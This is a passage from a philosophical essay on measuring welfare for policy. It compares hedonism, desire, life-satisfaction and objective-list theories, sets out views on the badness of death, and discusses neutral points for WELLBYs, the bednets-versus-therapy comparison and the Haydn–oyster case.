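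Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, often cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a severe famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, even though widows in Bengal were generally deprived at the time. Sen also compared Indian states and found more reported illness in Kerala, where people lived longest, than in Bihar, a poor state. These findings suggest that people's reports can depend heavily on what they consider normal, although the figures concern health rather than satisfaction with life.

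Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's ideas, describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme taught them about nutrition and their rights, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or protest about their conditions. Such information could lower people's satisfaction before anything else in their lives changed, which would give a planner who maximised satisfaction a reason to keep them uninformed.

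Desire and life-satisfaction theorists can reply that they count only informed and autonomous attitudes. But it is hard to say which attitudes are autonomous, since everyone's wishes depend partly on upbringing and circumstances. Elster distinguished people who deliberately adjust their aims from those whose wishes change without their noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A pianist who loses a hand and takes up teaching has not deceived herself. A planner that treats every such adjustment as a distortion will tell contented disabled people that they are wrong about their own lives.

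Hedonists have a simpler answer, which is that a hardship does someone less harm if they have really stopped minding it. If they are tired, hungry and in pain but don't complain, affect data may show it even when their satisfaction score does not. Hedonists have more difficulty with someone who is cheerful in conditions that almost anyone would call degrading. Many people think such a life is going badly despite the cheerfulness, and this judgement is one of the main reasons for adopting an objective list.

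### Objective lists

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bads include being deceived or deprived of liberty. James Griffin's list in *Well-Being* (1986) has accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships and the elements of a human life, such as autonomy. Griffin began from informed desires, so desire theories and objective-list theories can be close. Pleasure can be on the list, so an objective-list theorist can agree with hedonists that pain is bad.

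Sen and Nussbaum focus on what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including a life of normal length, bodily health, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. Their views are not strictly theories of welfare, because capabilities are opportunities and both wrote mainly about how to judge social conditions. Still, their views lead to measures that an objective-list theorist favours, such as life expectancy, schooling, disease and political freedom.

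The theory's main strength is that it matches firm judgements about particular cases. It explains what is wrong with the deceived businessman's life without relying on what he would think if he knew, and why the malnourished women were badly off before anyone told them.

The main weakness of the objective list theory is that its goods can be alien to the person who is supposed to benefit. Suppose a planner gives a woman thorough knowledge of chemistry that bores her and that she will never use. It's hard to believe that her life has gone better just because knowledge is on the list. Philosophers who share this doubt accept some form of the "resonance constraint", on which nothing can be good for a person unless they would, at least under suitable conditions, care about it. Parfit ends by presenting a composite view of this kind as worth considering, without committing himself to it. On this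 view, what is good for people is to have things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them.

A composite view avoids the chemistry case, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. If goods count only when people want them, political freedom doesn't benefit someone who has learned not to want it. Defenders can reply that she would want it if she were better informed, but the more they rely on this reply, the closer their view comes to the informed-desire theory.

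Another reply is to put autonomy on the list, so that imposing a good on someone takes away another good. But the textbook chapter *Happiness* notes that if a good counts only when it respects autonomy and makes people happy, it is unclear whether the other items are still separate goods. An objective-list theorist can also accept that knowledge is slightly good for the bored woman but deny that anyone may force it on her. A theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself permit anyone to interfere in their lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

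Objective lists can also seem arbitrary. Griffin and Nussbaum don't list the same things, and neither gives weights for comparing, say, two more years of schooling with a lower risk of depression. Some philosophers, following Aristotle, try to unify the list by saying that its items develop human nature. This gives a reason to include reasoning and friendship, but human nature also includes aggression, so they must still judge which parts are worth developing. Defenders reply that every theory rests on some judgement, including the hedonist's decision to list only one item. That is a fair answer about what goes on the list, but it doesn't help with the weights, whereas a hedonist has only one kind of thing to add up.

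### Using one measure as evidence for another

People who disagree about what welfare is can often use the same data. A hedonist may rely on life satisfaction because many more countries measure it than measure affect, and because people who feel better usually rate their lives higher. An objective-list theorist may treat low satisfaction as a sign that something on the list is missing. Anyone may use income as evidence that people can afford food, medicine and time with friends.

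Ladder scores are useful evidence for a hedonist only where the policy in question affects the scores and people's feelings in similar ways. National income predicts ladder scores but not positive emotions, so a hedonist who used the scores to judge a policy that raised incomes could overstate its benefit. The risk would probably be smaller for a policy that kept people in work or relieved chronic pain, because both are likely to move feelings and satisfaction in the same direction.

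An objective-list theorist has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If income is good because it pays for medicine, and medicine because it prevents illness, the list should include health and leave out income. Including both would make a rich country with poor health look better than it is. A hedonist would make the same mistake by adding the depression rate to a measure of affect that already includes how depressed people feel.

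### What each theory would choose

None of the four theories can rank all the invented policies from the table alone.

| Theory | What the table suggests | What else the planner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No clear choice | How people feel from day to day, how long depression lasts |
| Desire theories | A, if income is a good guide to fulfilled desires | Which life informed people would prefer |
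| Life-satisfaction theories | C, judged by the average score | Whether people's satisfaction is informed and autonomous |
| Objective lists | B or D | What the extra income pays for; education, friendship and freedom under each policy |

All four theories must also account for how long people live, which makes B and C especially hard to compare. A and D have the same life expectancy, so applying the theories to them doesn't require deciding what an extra year is worth.

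For a hedonist, the choice between A and D depends on whether other people's better feelings under A would outweigh the extra depression. Suppose people with depression have an average affect balance of −2 on the scale from −10 to +10, and everyone else under D has +4. D's overall average is then 3.82. With 8% of people depressed, A matches it only if everyone else averages about 4.33. If people with depression are depressed for only a third of the year and feel like everyone else the rest of the time, 4.1 would be enough. A's extra $20,000 could plausibly raise affect by 0.1, but a rise of 0.33 is much more doubtful.

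A life-satisfaction theorist would choose A over D because A's average score is 0.2 points higher, unless they gave extra weight to people with very low scores. An objective-list theorist would probably choose D because it has less depression. A's extra income would count only if it paid for something else on the list. If it paid for much better schools, for example, this theorist could choose A instead.

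A desire theorist would ask what people would choose if they understood both lives, and the answer may depend on which life they have lived. People under A might get used to their higher income and be glad they didn't get D, while people under D might be equally glad they didn't get A. Parfit discusses a smaller case of this kind, a choice between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, in which he would not regret either choice. He suggests comparing how strongly he would prefer each evening after choosing it. To apply this to A and D, the planner would have to compare how strong preferences are in two populations that had come to expect different things from life.

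## How much an extra year of life is worth

Policy B would give people 16 more years of life than C, but they would be less satisfied with their lives. To compare the two, the planner has to decide whether it is bad for people to die, and if so why, and how good a year has to be before living through it benefits someone. Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) show in *The elephant in the bednet* that different answers can reverse the ranking of real charities.

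### Is death bad for the person who dies?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death isn't bad for the person who dies. While someone is alive, death hasn't happened to them, and once they are dead, there is nobody left for it to be bad for. Epicureans accept that dying can be painful and that a death can be terrible for the family.

The best-known reply is Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel agreed that being dead is not an unpleasant condition, but argued that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would have had if they had lived longer. Philosophers call this view deprivationism. Nagel did not count mere survival among those good things, pointing out that almost nobody would prefer a twenty-year coma ending in death to dying immediately.

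Epicureans say nothing can be bad for people unless they experience it as bad. Nagel answered with the case of an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A carer satisfies all his remaining desires and he doesn't mind his condition, yet most people would think something terrible had happened to him. To explain why, they have to compare his life with the one he could have had.

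Epicureans also ask when death is bad for someone, since the person is never both dead and there to suffer it. Nagel thought that some misfortunes have no definite time. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan gives a simpler reply, which compares the person's whole life with the longer one they would otherwise have had. If the longer life would have been better for them, death was bad for them, even though they no longer exist. Hedonists can accept this reply too, because a longer life can contain more pleasure.

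The Roman Epicurean Lucretius added that nobody minds not having existed before birth, so it makes no sense to mind not existing after death. Nagel replied that a man who dies at 30 could have lived longer but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. That seems right for most people, but it is less convincing for someone who grew from an embryo that was frozen for years, because the same embryo could have been implanted earlier.

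Epicureanism is hard to accept in practice. A strict Epicurean's only reason to save a healthy 25-year-old is for the sake of other people. Plant and colleagues note that few philosophers accept this version, though more may sympathise with a weaker one, which holds that death can be bad but living well matters more than living long. *The badness of death and priorities in health* concludes that deprivationism is a more plausible basis for setting health priorities.

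### Which deaths are worst?

Deprivationists measure how bad a death is by multiplying the years lost by how good those years would have been. This fits what most people think about the deaths of adults. Nagel's example was that people regard Keats's death in his twenties as tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82.

Nagel doubted that Tolstoy lost little by dying when he did. Someone might argue that dying at the end of a normal human lifespan is no misfortune for a person, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. Nagel was inclined to disagree, because the fact that everyone dies within about a century doesn't show that living longer wouldn't be good. A planner who thought that only deaths before 80 were misfortunes would see little reason to raise life expectancy from A's 80 years to B's 88.

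Deprivationism fits common opinion less well for the very young. Because they have the most years to lose, it implies that the worst time to die is just after a person begins to exist. McMahan believes that people begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably close to 28 weeks after conception. A deprivationist who agreed would have to say that death is worse for a 28-week-old fetus than for a teenager, which McMahan finds hard to believe.

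A deprivationist could count only deaths after birth, but death would then have no weight just before birth and its greatest weight just after. According to Plant and colleagues, earlier versions of the Global Burden of Disease study treated death as worst at age 10, while a later version treated the deaths of infants as worse than those of 10-year-olds and gave stillbirths no weight.

McMahan's alternative is the time-relative interest account, which he explains in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. It starts from a thought experiment of Parfit's. A man's body is dying, and a surgeon transplants half of his brain into each of his two identical brothers, whose own brains no longer work. The two people who result can't both be him, so he seems to have ceased to exist. But Parfit thought the man had kept most of what matters in survival, because his memories, beliefs and character continue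 in both people. If so, people have reason to care about their future because of these psychological connections, not because the person in that future will be them.

Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, a person's psychological connections to their future self can be strong or weak. McMahan concludes that the strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely they are connected to the future self who would receive it. A newborn has almost no connection to the adult it would become, so it has only a weak interest in the many good years it would lose by dying. Death therefore becomes worse for the child as its mind develops, even though fewer years remain.

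The table compares the views for three people who would each live to 80 if saved now. It uses a simplified version of the model in Plant and colleagues' report, in which connection rises evenly from zero at birth to full strength at a chosen age, and every year of life is equally good.

| View | 1-year-old | 25-year-old | 70-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivationism | 79 years | 55 years | 10 years |
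| Time-relative, full connection at 5 | 15.8 years | 55 years | 10 years |
| Time-relative, full connection at 25 | 3.2 years | 55 years | 10 years |
| Epicureanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deprivationist would save the infant first, and someone who accepts the time-relative account would save the 25-year-old. An Epicurean would have to decide based on the effects on other people, and might save whoever has young children.

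The time-relative account doesn't settle whether to save the infant or the 70-year-old, because that depends on the age at which connection becomes complete. *The badness of death and priorities in health* uses a different weight, half, which reduces an infant's loss from 86 healthy years to 43, compared with 71 for a 15-year-old. McMahan also thinks that connections normally weaken over time in adults, so the 25-year-old's interest in her seventies should count for less than it does in the table. *Severity and death* calls the account promising but concludes that it needs more work before health services can use it.

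### Problems for the time-relative account

If a fetus has little interest in its own future, it might seem acceptable for a pregnant woman to take a drug that will disable her child. McMahan originally answered that the injury harms the strong interests the child will later have, whereas an abortion prevents those interests from arising. He now thinks this answer often fails. For example, a woman born with spina bifida may meet a different partner and have different children because of her condition. As an adult she may have no reason to regret the condition, since without it she would have few of the people and projects she cares about.

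In another of McMahan's cases, doctors can save a fetus only by causing it moderate suffering for a few weeks. It would then have some neutral years followed by many happy ones. On his account, the fetus has almost no interest in happiness so far away, so there is hardly any reason to treat it. Yet McMahan suspects that most people would want the doctors to do so. If the fetus's later happiness is a reason to save it, the same seems true of any infant, and it is no longer clear why an infant's death should count for so much less than an adult's.

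The philosopher Tim Campbell raised a problem that matters especially to planners, and McMahan replied to it in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*. It concerns three options:

| Option | Alex dies | Ben dies |
|---|---|---|
| X | soon after birth | at 80 |
| Y | at 30 | at 80 |
| Z | at 70 | soon after birth |

Y seems better than X because Alex gains 30 years and Ben loses nothing. On the time-relative account, Z is better than Y because giving a 30-year-old 40 more years matters more than saving a newborn. But this makes the ranking circular, because X seems better than Z. If a doctor can save only one of two newborns, it seems right to save the one who will live longer.

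Campbell concluded that it is a mistake to put young adults ahead of newborns. McMahan accepts the circle. He argues that Alex's years can count for more in one comparison than in another, because the strength of Alex's interest in them depends on whether the alternative is dying as a newborn or at 30. When all three options are available, he thinks there is a strong case for Y.

McMahan's reply may satisfy someone who compares options two at a time, but it is little help to a planner who uses an objective function, because a function that gives each option a number can't produce a circular ranking. McMahan also says that his account concerns what people have reason to care about at a particular time, not how much worse a death makes the outcome. A planner who maximises total welfare could therefore accept the account and still count every lost year in full.

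### The WELLBY and the neutral point

To value lost years, a planner also needs to measure how good they would have been. One way is to use WELLBYs, each of which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. This is simple when a policy only makes people more satisfied.

Extending a life is harder to value because a dead person has no satisfaction score to compare with. The planner has to choose a neutral point, the level at which a further year is neither good nor bad for the person. A year at 6 is worth six WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but only one if it is 5. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give a formula for the value of saving a life:

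WELLBYs gained = Σ (Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ + G × NR

- Wₜ is the person's wellbeing in year t, and the sum (Σ) covers each year that they gain.
- N is the neutral point.
- δ is a discount rate, which gives later years less weight because the future is uncertain.
- G is the grief that each other person avoids, and NR is the number of those people.

In one example, a person whose life is saved lives for another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. Leaving out grief and discounting, those years are worth (7 − 5) × 30, or 60 WELLBYs, if the neutral point is 5. If the neutral point is 2, they are worth (7 − 2) × 30, or 150 WELLBYs, which is two and a half times as much for the same life.

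The other terms usually matter less. A discount rate of 1% a year would reduce the 150 to about 129. Plant and colleagues estimate that a child's death lowers each family member's satisfaction by 0.72 points at first and that the effect fades over five years. In a household with four other people, the total loss is about 7 WELLBYs. They think this is too high, because saving someone's life only postpones the grief.

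A common objection is that the formula values some people's lives more than others'. With a neutral point of 2, an extra year is worth 5.8 WELLBYs to someone at Finland's average of 7.8, but only about one to someone at Rwanda's average of around 3. Plant and colleagues reply that people can matter equally and still benefit by different amounts, which most people accept when they would save someone in their twenties before someone in their seventies. This explains how the calculation can treat people as equals, but someone who thinks each person has an equal claim to be rescued can still object to using it to choose whom to save.

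### What people say when asked about the neutral point

Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates and converted those from surveys that used a 0 to 100 scale. The estimates range from 0.56 to 6.05.

| What the survey asked | People surveyed | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| At what point on the ladder life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
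| How much length of life to trade for quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Which policy to choose, when policies save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| At what level being alive is preferable to being dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Which policy to choose, when policies save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |
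| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |

The estimates average 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Neither average is very reliable, because both combine answers to different questions. Without the two highest estimates, the unweighted average would be about 1.9. The two results from Brazil, China and the UK account for 88% of the weight in the weighted average.

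The UK government's guidance on wellbeing cites an estimate of 2 for the neutral point. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on this estimate because the study behind it isn't publicly available, had only 75 participants and used a method designed for valuing health. They recommend that analysts show how their results change with different neutral points.

The estimates of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same pilot survey, run by the Happier Lives Institute, where Dupret and Plant work. In the survey, 69.5% of participants said they would put themselves at 5 if they were equally satisfied and dissatisfied with their life. Some also said at what level of satisfaction their life would stop being worth living, ignoring its effects on others. Of these, 48.1% answered 0 and 21.5% answered 1.

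People can give different answers to the two questions without contradicting themselves. Someone who values happiness more than satisfaction may expect to enjoy parts of a life that they would rate 2. Even someone who accepts a life-satisfaction theory may think that each person should decide when their life is worth continuing, and may want to continue even when dissatisfied.

The answers may also be misleading. Participants may have imagined being dissatisfied temporarily rather than for the rest of their lives, thought of their families despite the instructions, or felt that it was wrong to call any life not worth living. People who would want to live no matter how dissatisfied they were could not answer below 0, so the true average may be lower than 1.26.

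The figure of 5.30 may depend on how the scale was labelled. The pilot's scale ran from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied", which makes 5 the natural neutral point. On the OECD's standard scale, 0 means "not at all satisfied", so 5 is less clearly neutral.

### Why 0 and 5 are both hard to defend

If the neutral point is 0, no life can be bad for the person living it, because nobody can score below 0. Even a life of constant agony would be worth extending. A planner who used 0 would also favour saving lives over improving them, since each extra year would get the highest value the scale allows.

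A neutral point of 5 is easier to justify in theory. If welfare is satisfaction with life, and someone at 5 is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, their welfare is presumably zero. But many people rate their lives below 5, and saving their lives would then count as harming them. The average Rwandan would lose about two WELLBYs with each extra year of life, although Plant and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of Rwandans said they were happy or very happy. Even a neutral point of 2 would mean that the average person in Afghanistan, at 1.4 on the ladder, would be better off dead.

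Plant and colleagues suggest that people may have a duty to save someone who is below the neutral point, even when living longer would be bad for that person. Improving the lives of people below the neutral point also counts as a benefit. But a planner who only maximises WELLBYs has no such duty to save lives. If the neutral point is 5, each year that someone with depression lives at 4 lowers the total by one, so the total would be higher if they died.

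Dupret and Plant think that setting the neutral point anywhere between 0 and 5 avoids the worst results of both extremes but has no theory behind it. They suggest that the right point depends on what welfare is. For a hedonist, it is where happiness and unhappiness balance, which may be 5 on a happiness scale. That might correspond to about 2 on a life-satisfaction scale, if people at 2 are on average neither happy nor unhappy. On a life-satisfaction theory, people could set their own neutral points, which would make surveys more relevant but an average a poor guide to any one person's life.

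### Bednets or therapy?

Plant and colleagues compared charities that work in poor countries. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out insecticide-treated bednets, which mainly save lives, and StrongMinds provides group therapy for depression. Therapy produced an estimated 77 WELLBYs per $1,000. This estimate doesn't depend on the neutral point, because therapy improves lives without extending them.

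The estimate for the nets assumes that an average person who would have died of malaria at 20 instead lives to 70, with a satisfaction of 4.95. With a neutral point of 0, those 50 years are worth about 247 WELLBYs. Preventing one death costs about $3,000, so the nets produce about 83 WELLBYs per $1,000 by saving lives. Less grief and higher incomes bring the total to about 90. That is about 17% more than the 77 for therapy, although the report's summary puts the difference at 30%.

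The nets lose this lead as the neutral point rises. With a neutral point of 2, they produce about 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 by the same method. At 5, the extra years have slightly negative value, so the nets' benefit comes only from their effects on grief and income, and therapy is about 12 times as cost-effective. An Epicurean would count only those effects at any neutral point.

The time-relative account also favours therapy, because 58% of people who die of malaria are under five. Even with a neutral point of 0, the nets produce only about 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 if children become fully connected to their future selves at 5, or about 41 if this happens at 25.

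Plant and colleagues also consider what donors should do if they are unsure which view is right. One method is to average the results, weighting each view by how likely it is to be true. A donor undecided between Epicureanism and deprivationism with a neutral point of 0 would have to be about 84% confident in deprivationism for nets to be the better choice.

The factual estimates also matter. On Plant and colleagues' figures, the two charities tie when the neutral point is about 0.7. GiveWell, another charity evaluator, estimated a much larger effect of bednets on later income. Using its figure, adjusted for social comparison, would raise that point to about 1.5. If therapy were half as effective as Plant and colleagues estimated, the charities would tie at about 3. The Happier Lives Institute has since updated many of the estimates, notably the one for StrongMinds, so the comparison doesn't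 show which charity is better now.

### The neutral point in the invented example

A planner can score each hypothetical policy by subtracting the neutral point from average satisfaction and multiplying the result by life expectancy. This is the formula without discounting or grief, applied to a whole life, and it assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.

| Neutral point | A | B | C | D |
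|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | **572** | 547.2 | 544 |
| 1.26 | 459.2 | **461.1** | 456.5 | 443.2 |
| 1.55 | **436** | 435.6 | 435.6 | 420 |
| 2 | 400 | 396 | **403.2** | 384 |
| 5 | 160 | 132 | **187.2** | 144 |

B has the highest score if the neutral point is below 1.5, A if it is between 1.5 and 1.6, and C if it is above 1.6. Of the eight survey estimates, two are below 1.5 and six are above 1.6, so none puts A first. D never scores highest, because people live as long under D as under A but are 0.2 points less satisfied. D's lower depression rate affects its score only through satisfaction.

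B and C tie when the neutral point is 1.55, just as they do at an exchange rate of 0.07 points of satisfaction for each year of life. With that neutral point, an extra year at 7.05, halfway between B's satisfaction and C's, is worth 7.05 − 1.55, or 5.5 WELLBYs. Spread over 80 years, the average of their life expectancies, that is about 0.07 points a year. Choosing a neutral point therefore sets an exchange rate between satisfaction and length of life, even if the planner never states one.

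When B and C are nearly tied, small errors in measuring satisfaction matter as much as the choice of neutral point. With a neutral point of 2, C beats B by 7.2 WELLBYs over a lifetime, but B would catch up if its average satisfaction were only 0.08 points higher. With a neutral point of 5, B's average would need to be more than 0.6 points higher.

The scores also count every extra year equally, as a deprivationist would. Suppose one newborn in eleven died at birth under A and everyone else lived to 88. Life expectancy would be 80, and preventing those deaths would raise it to B's 88. A deprivationist would value preventing them as much as giving everyone eight more years in old age. It would be worth far less on the time-relative account, because newborns have almost no interest in the years they would gain. A strict Epicurean would give no weight to the extra years in either case and choose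 C for its higher satisfaction.

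## A long mild life against a short excellent one

Multiplying welfare per year by length of life, as in the scores for policies B and C, treats a long mild life as equal to a short excellent one whenever the products match. This seems harmless when the lives are as similar as they are under those policies, but many people think it gives the wrong answer in more extreme cases, and some philosophers conclude that welfare can't be summed across a life.

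### How often length and quality conflict

Length of life and health mostly improve together, but at different rates. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* compares life expectancy with healthy life expectancy. Both rose between 2000 and 2019, but life expectancy rose more, so the worldwide gap between them grew from 8.5 years to 9.6. *Targeting Reduced Glutathione (GSH) to Promote Metabolic Health* cites more recent WHO figures of about 71 years for life expectancy and about 61.9 for healthy life expectancy.

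The United States has the largest gap (12.4 years), followed by Australia (12.1). Lesotho has the smallest (6.5), but people there die much younger. A large gap doesn't mean that people would have been better off dying sooner. As with the depression rate, a planner could reduce the gap by letting seriously ill people die.

Patients sometimes have to choose between a longer life and a better one. In 1981, removing the larynx gave patients with advanced laryngeal cancer a better chance of survival than radiation did, but they lost their normal speech, which radiation preserved. Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker asked 37 healthy volunteers (12 executives and 25 firefighters) how they valued speech and survival, and estimated that about 20% would choose radiation. That is only seven or eight people, and they were imagining a loss to which they might have partly adapted. Still,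 it suggests that a substantial minority would risk an earlier death to avoid living with a serious disability.

### Haydn and the oyster

In a thought experiment by Crisp (1997), a soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, which feels nothing but a mild bodily pleasure, like that of a drunk person in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

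The case descends from J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge philosopher. He argued in the 1920s that a barely conscious creature with a little pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than any human being. The argument for choosing the oyster has four premises:

1. A single scale, with a zero point and equal units, can measure the value of every experience.
2. The value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments.
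3. The oyster's pleasure is worth more than zero and never fades, so it enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first.
4. The oyster's life can be as long as the soul likes.

Any positive amount, repeated often enough, exceeds any finite total, so the oyster's life becomes the better one if it is long enough. Crisp notes that this problem arises for hedonism and for any other theory of welfare that measures goods on a single scale of this kind.

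If Haydn's life satisfaction averaged 8 and the neutral point is 2, his 77 years are worth 77 × (8 − 2), or 462 WELLBYs. A life at 2.01 gains 0.01 WELLBYs a year, so it matches Haydn's total after 46,200 years.

That figure is very sensitive to the neutral point. If the true value is 2.02, each of the oyster's years is slightly bad, and 46,200 of them add up to −462. No survey could detect the difference, which is a good practical reason not to trust such a sum. This doesn't defeat the argument, though, because a life at 3 would be safely above the neutral point and would match Haydn's total after 462 years.

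McTaggart accepted his conclusion, and the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* also defends choosing the oyster. Someone who agrees can say that nobody has a reliable intuition about 46,200 years, and that people who recoil from the oyster's life are imagining how bored they would be, although the oyster isn't bored. This may explain some of the reluctance, but probably not all of it, since many people would still choose Haydn after remembering that the oyster enjoys every minute.

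### Ways to avoid choosing the oyster

Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures conflicts with the premise that one scale can measure everything. As Crisp reads him, one pleasure is higher than another if people who have properly enjoyed both would not give it up for any amount of the other. The pleasure Haydn took in conducting a symphony when Oxford gave him a degree could then be worth more than an oyster life of any length. Kraut (2024) answers McTaggart similarly, arguing that having enough distinctively human goods is better than having any amount of what an oyster can enjoy.

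This reply has trouble with gradual changes. A series of lives could begin with Haydn's, at level 8 for 77 years, with each later life ten times as long as the one before but 0.1 points lower. Each step looks like an improvement, yet after 59 steps the level is down to 2.1. Anyone who thinks that no length of life at 2.1 can match Haydn's seems forced to say that somewhere in the series a drop of 0.1 outweighs a tenfold increase in length. Crisp, who accepts Mill's view, acknowledges a similar puzzle about pleasures ranging from the bodily to the intellectual. Somewhere along that range a small change must make an infinitely large difference in value, and it is hard to see why.

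A planner who took the view literally would also prefer a little more of a higher pleasure for one person to any amount of a lower pleasure. Crisp thinks the practical results need not be so bad, because people need physical comfort before they can pursue higher pleasures.

Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill allowed quality and quantity to be traded off, as people do when they choose wine, and that this is enough to answer the oyster case. But if quality only multiplies the value of a pleasure, a long enough oyster life would still be better than Haydn's. Counting each of Haydn's years a thousand times would raise the required length from 46,200 years to 46.2 million. Some limit on what quantity can achieve seems necessary.

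One way to limit the total value of an endless life is to assume that repeated experiences lose value. The oyster's enjoyment doesn't fade, but perhaps its thousandth identical year adds less to its life than the first. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless life at 2.01 is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1 WELLBY in total, while Haydn's is worth about 323. But the value has to fall fast enough. If the second year counted for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on, the total would still grow without limit.

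The idea that repeated pleasures count for less has unwelcome results once pain is considered. If repeated agony also counted for less, a million years of it would be hardly worse than a thousand. If only pleasures lost value, a life with constant amounts of both, and more pleasure than pain, would eventually turn bad although no day in it was worse than any other. In a chapter called *Well-Being and Time*, Kraut rejects the idea that goods lose value over time and relies instead on two orders of value.

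Economists who study population size have suggested that an additional person makes the world better only if their welfare is above a critical level. The same idea could apply to the years within a life. With a critical level of 4, each of the oyster's years counts as −1.99, so living longer only makes its life worse. But the same rule implies that someone whose remaining years would all be at 3 would have a better life by dying now, even though each of those years would be good for them. Counting years below the critical level as zero avoids this. In either version, a life at 4.01 still matches Haydn's after 30,800 years. This is easier to accept than the same result for the oyster, because a life at 4.01 is much better than the oyster's.

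The series of ever-longer lives favours the oyster only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. The philosopher Larry Temkin questions this assumption in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), arguing that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. A large gain in length can outweigh a small loss of quality between neighbouring lives in the series, but the difference in quality between Haydn's life and the oyster's may matter so much that length becomes irrelevant. Every step could then be an improvement even though the last life is worse than the first.

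Temkin's suggestion fits what many people think about each pair of lives, but it makes choosing difficult. Someone who followed these preferences would pay a little for each move along the series and again to return to Haydn's life, ending up where they started with less money. Each life in the series would be worse than some other, so none would be the best. As with McMahan's circular ranking, no objective function could match these preferences.

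Some of these proposals would also change the choice between B and C. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, C scores about 391 and B about 382, even with a neutral point of 0, which otherwise favours B. A critical level of 4 has the same effect on the scores as a neutral point of 4, giving C 259 and B 220. Mill's distinction can't be applied here, because the table doesn't show what people enjoy under either policy.

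### The order of good and bad years

David Velleman's essay *Well-Being and Time* challenges the premise that a life is worth the sum of its moments. He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and improves until it ends in a happy retirement, while the other begins happily and declines into misery. If the improving life has five 16-year periods scored at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the declining life has the same periods in reverse, both are worth 320 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 2. Most people would probably still consider the improving life better.

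Velleman thinks that people asked why they prefer happiness in old age to happiness in childhood would more likely say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. He doubts that they secretly imagine the later happiness as more intense, as a defender of adding up might suspect. He also argues that if adding up were right, fifteen happy years at the start would be like money in the bank, permanently raising the lowest value that the life could end up with, and people don't read the opening chapters of a biography that way.

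Velleman's explanation is that how events are connected matters, because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. If a politician wins an election after years of work, the victory shows that the work was worthwhile, whereas a lottery win that let him retire would make the work irrelevant, even if he felt equally well off afterwards. Later years do not count for more simply because they are later. Velleman suspects that a politician who had to choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else, would be indifferent. The politician would care a great deal, however, about whether the success rewarded a long struggle or came just before a collapse.

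Velleman also describes two people who each have ten difficult years of marriage and then become happy. One divorces, remarries and regards the first marriage as a waste. The other stays, and the troubles become the basis of a better relationship. Even if the two are equally well off at every moment, he thinks the second life may be better. A desire theorist could say that only the second person got what they originally wanted. Velleman replies by supposing that both had always wanted a new partner just as much but hadn't acted on it. Each then fulfils one old desire and abandons another, but Velleman still prefers the life in which the effort paid off.

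Kraut's chapter argues instead that narrative should count only when it affects what people experience. People who consider ten years of their lives wasted often feel regret, and an adequate measure of their later welfare would already include that regret. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* takes an intermediate position, arguing that the shape of a life, in one sense of the phrase, can be good or bad for a person at particular moments. If so, a planner could still add up welfare across moments, provided the measure of each moment reflected its relation to the past, which ordinary surveys of satisfaction or affect do not capture.

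Velleman's argument implies that average scores by age leave out something about how lives go, and that a planner would need to know people's histories to find it. It doesn't justify moving resources from children to pensioners so that lives improve over time, because an improvement that the government arranged by making childhood worse would not redeem anything.

### How people judge pain after it ends

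Psychologists have found that people don't judge past experiences by adding up the pleasure and pain in them. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first, and half did the long one first. When they then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

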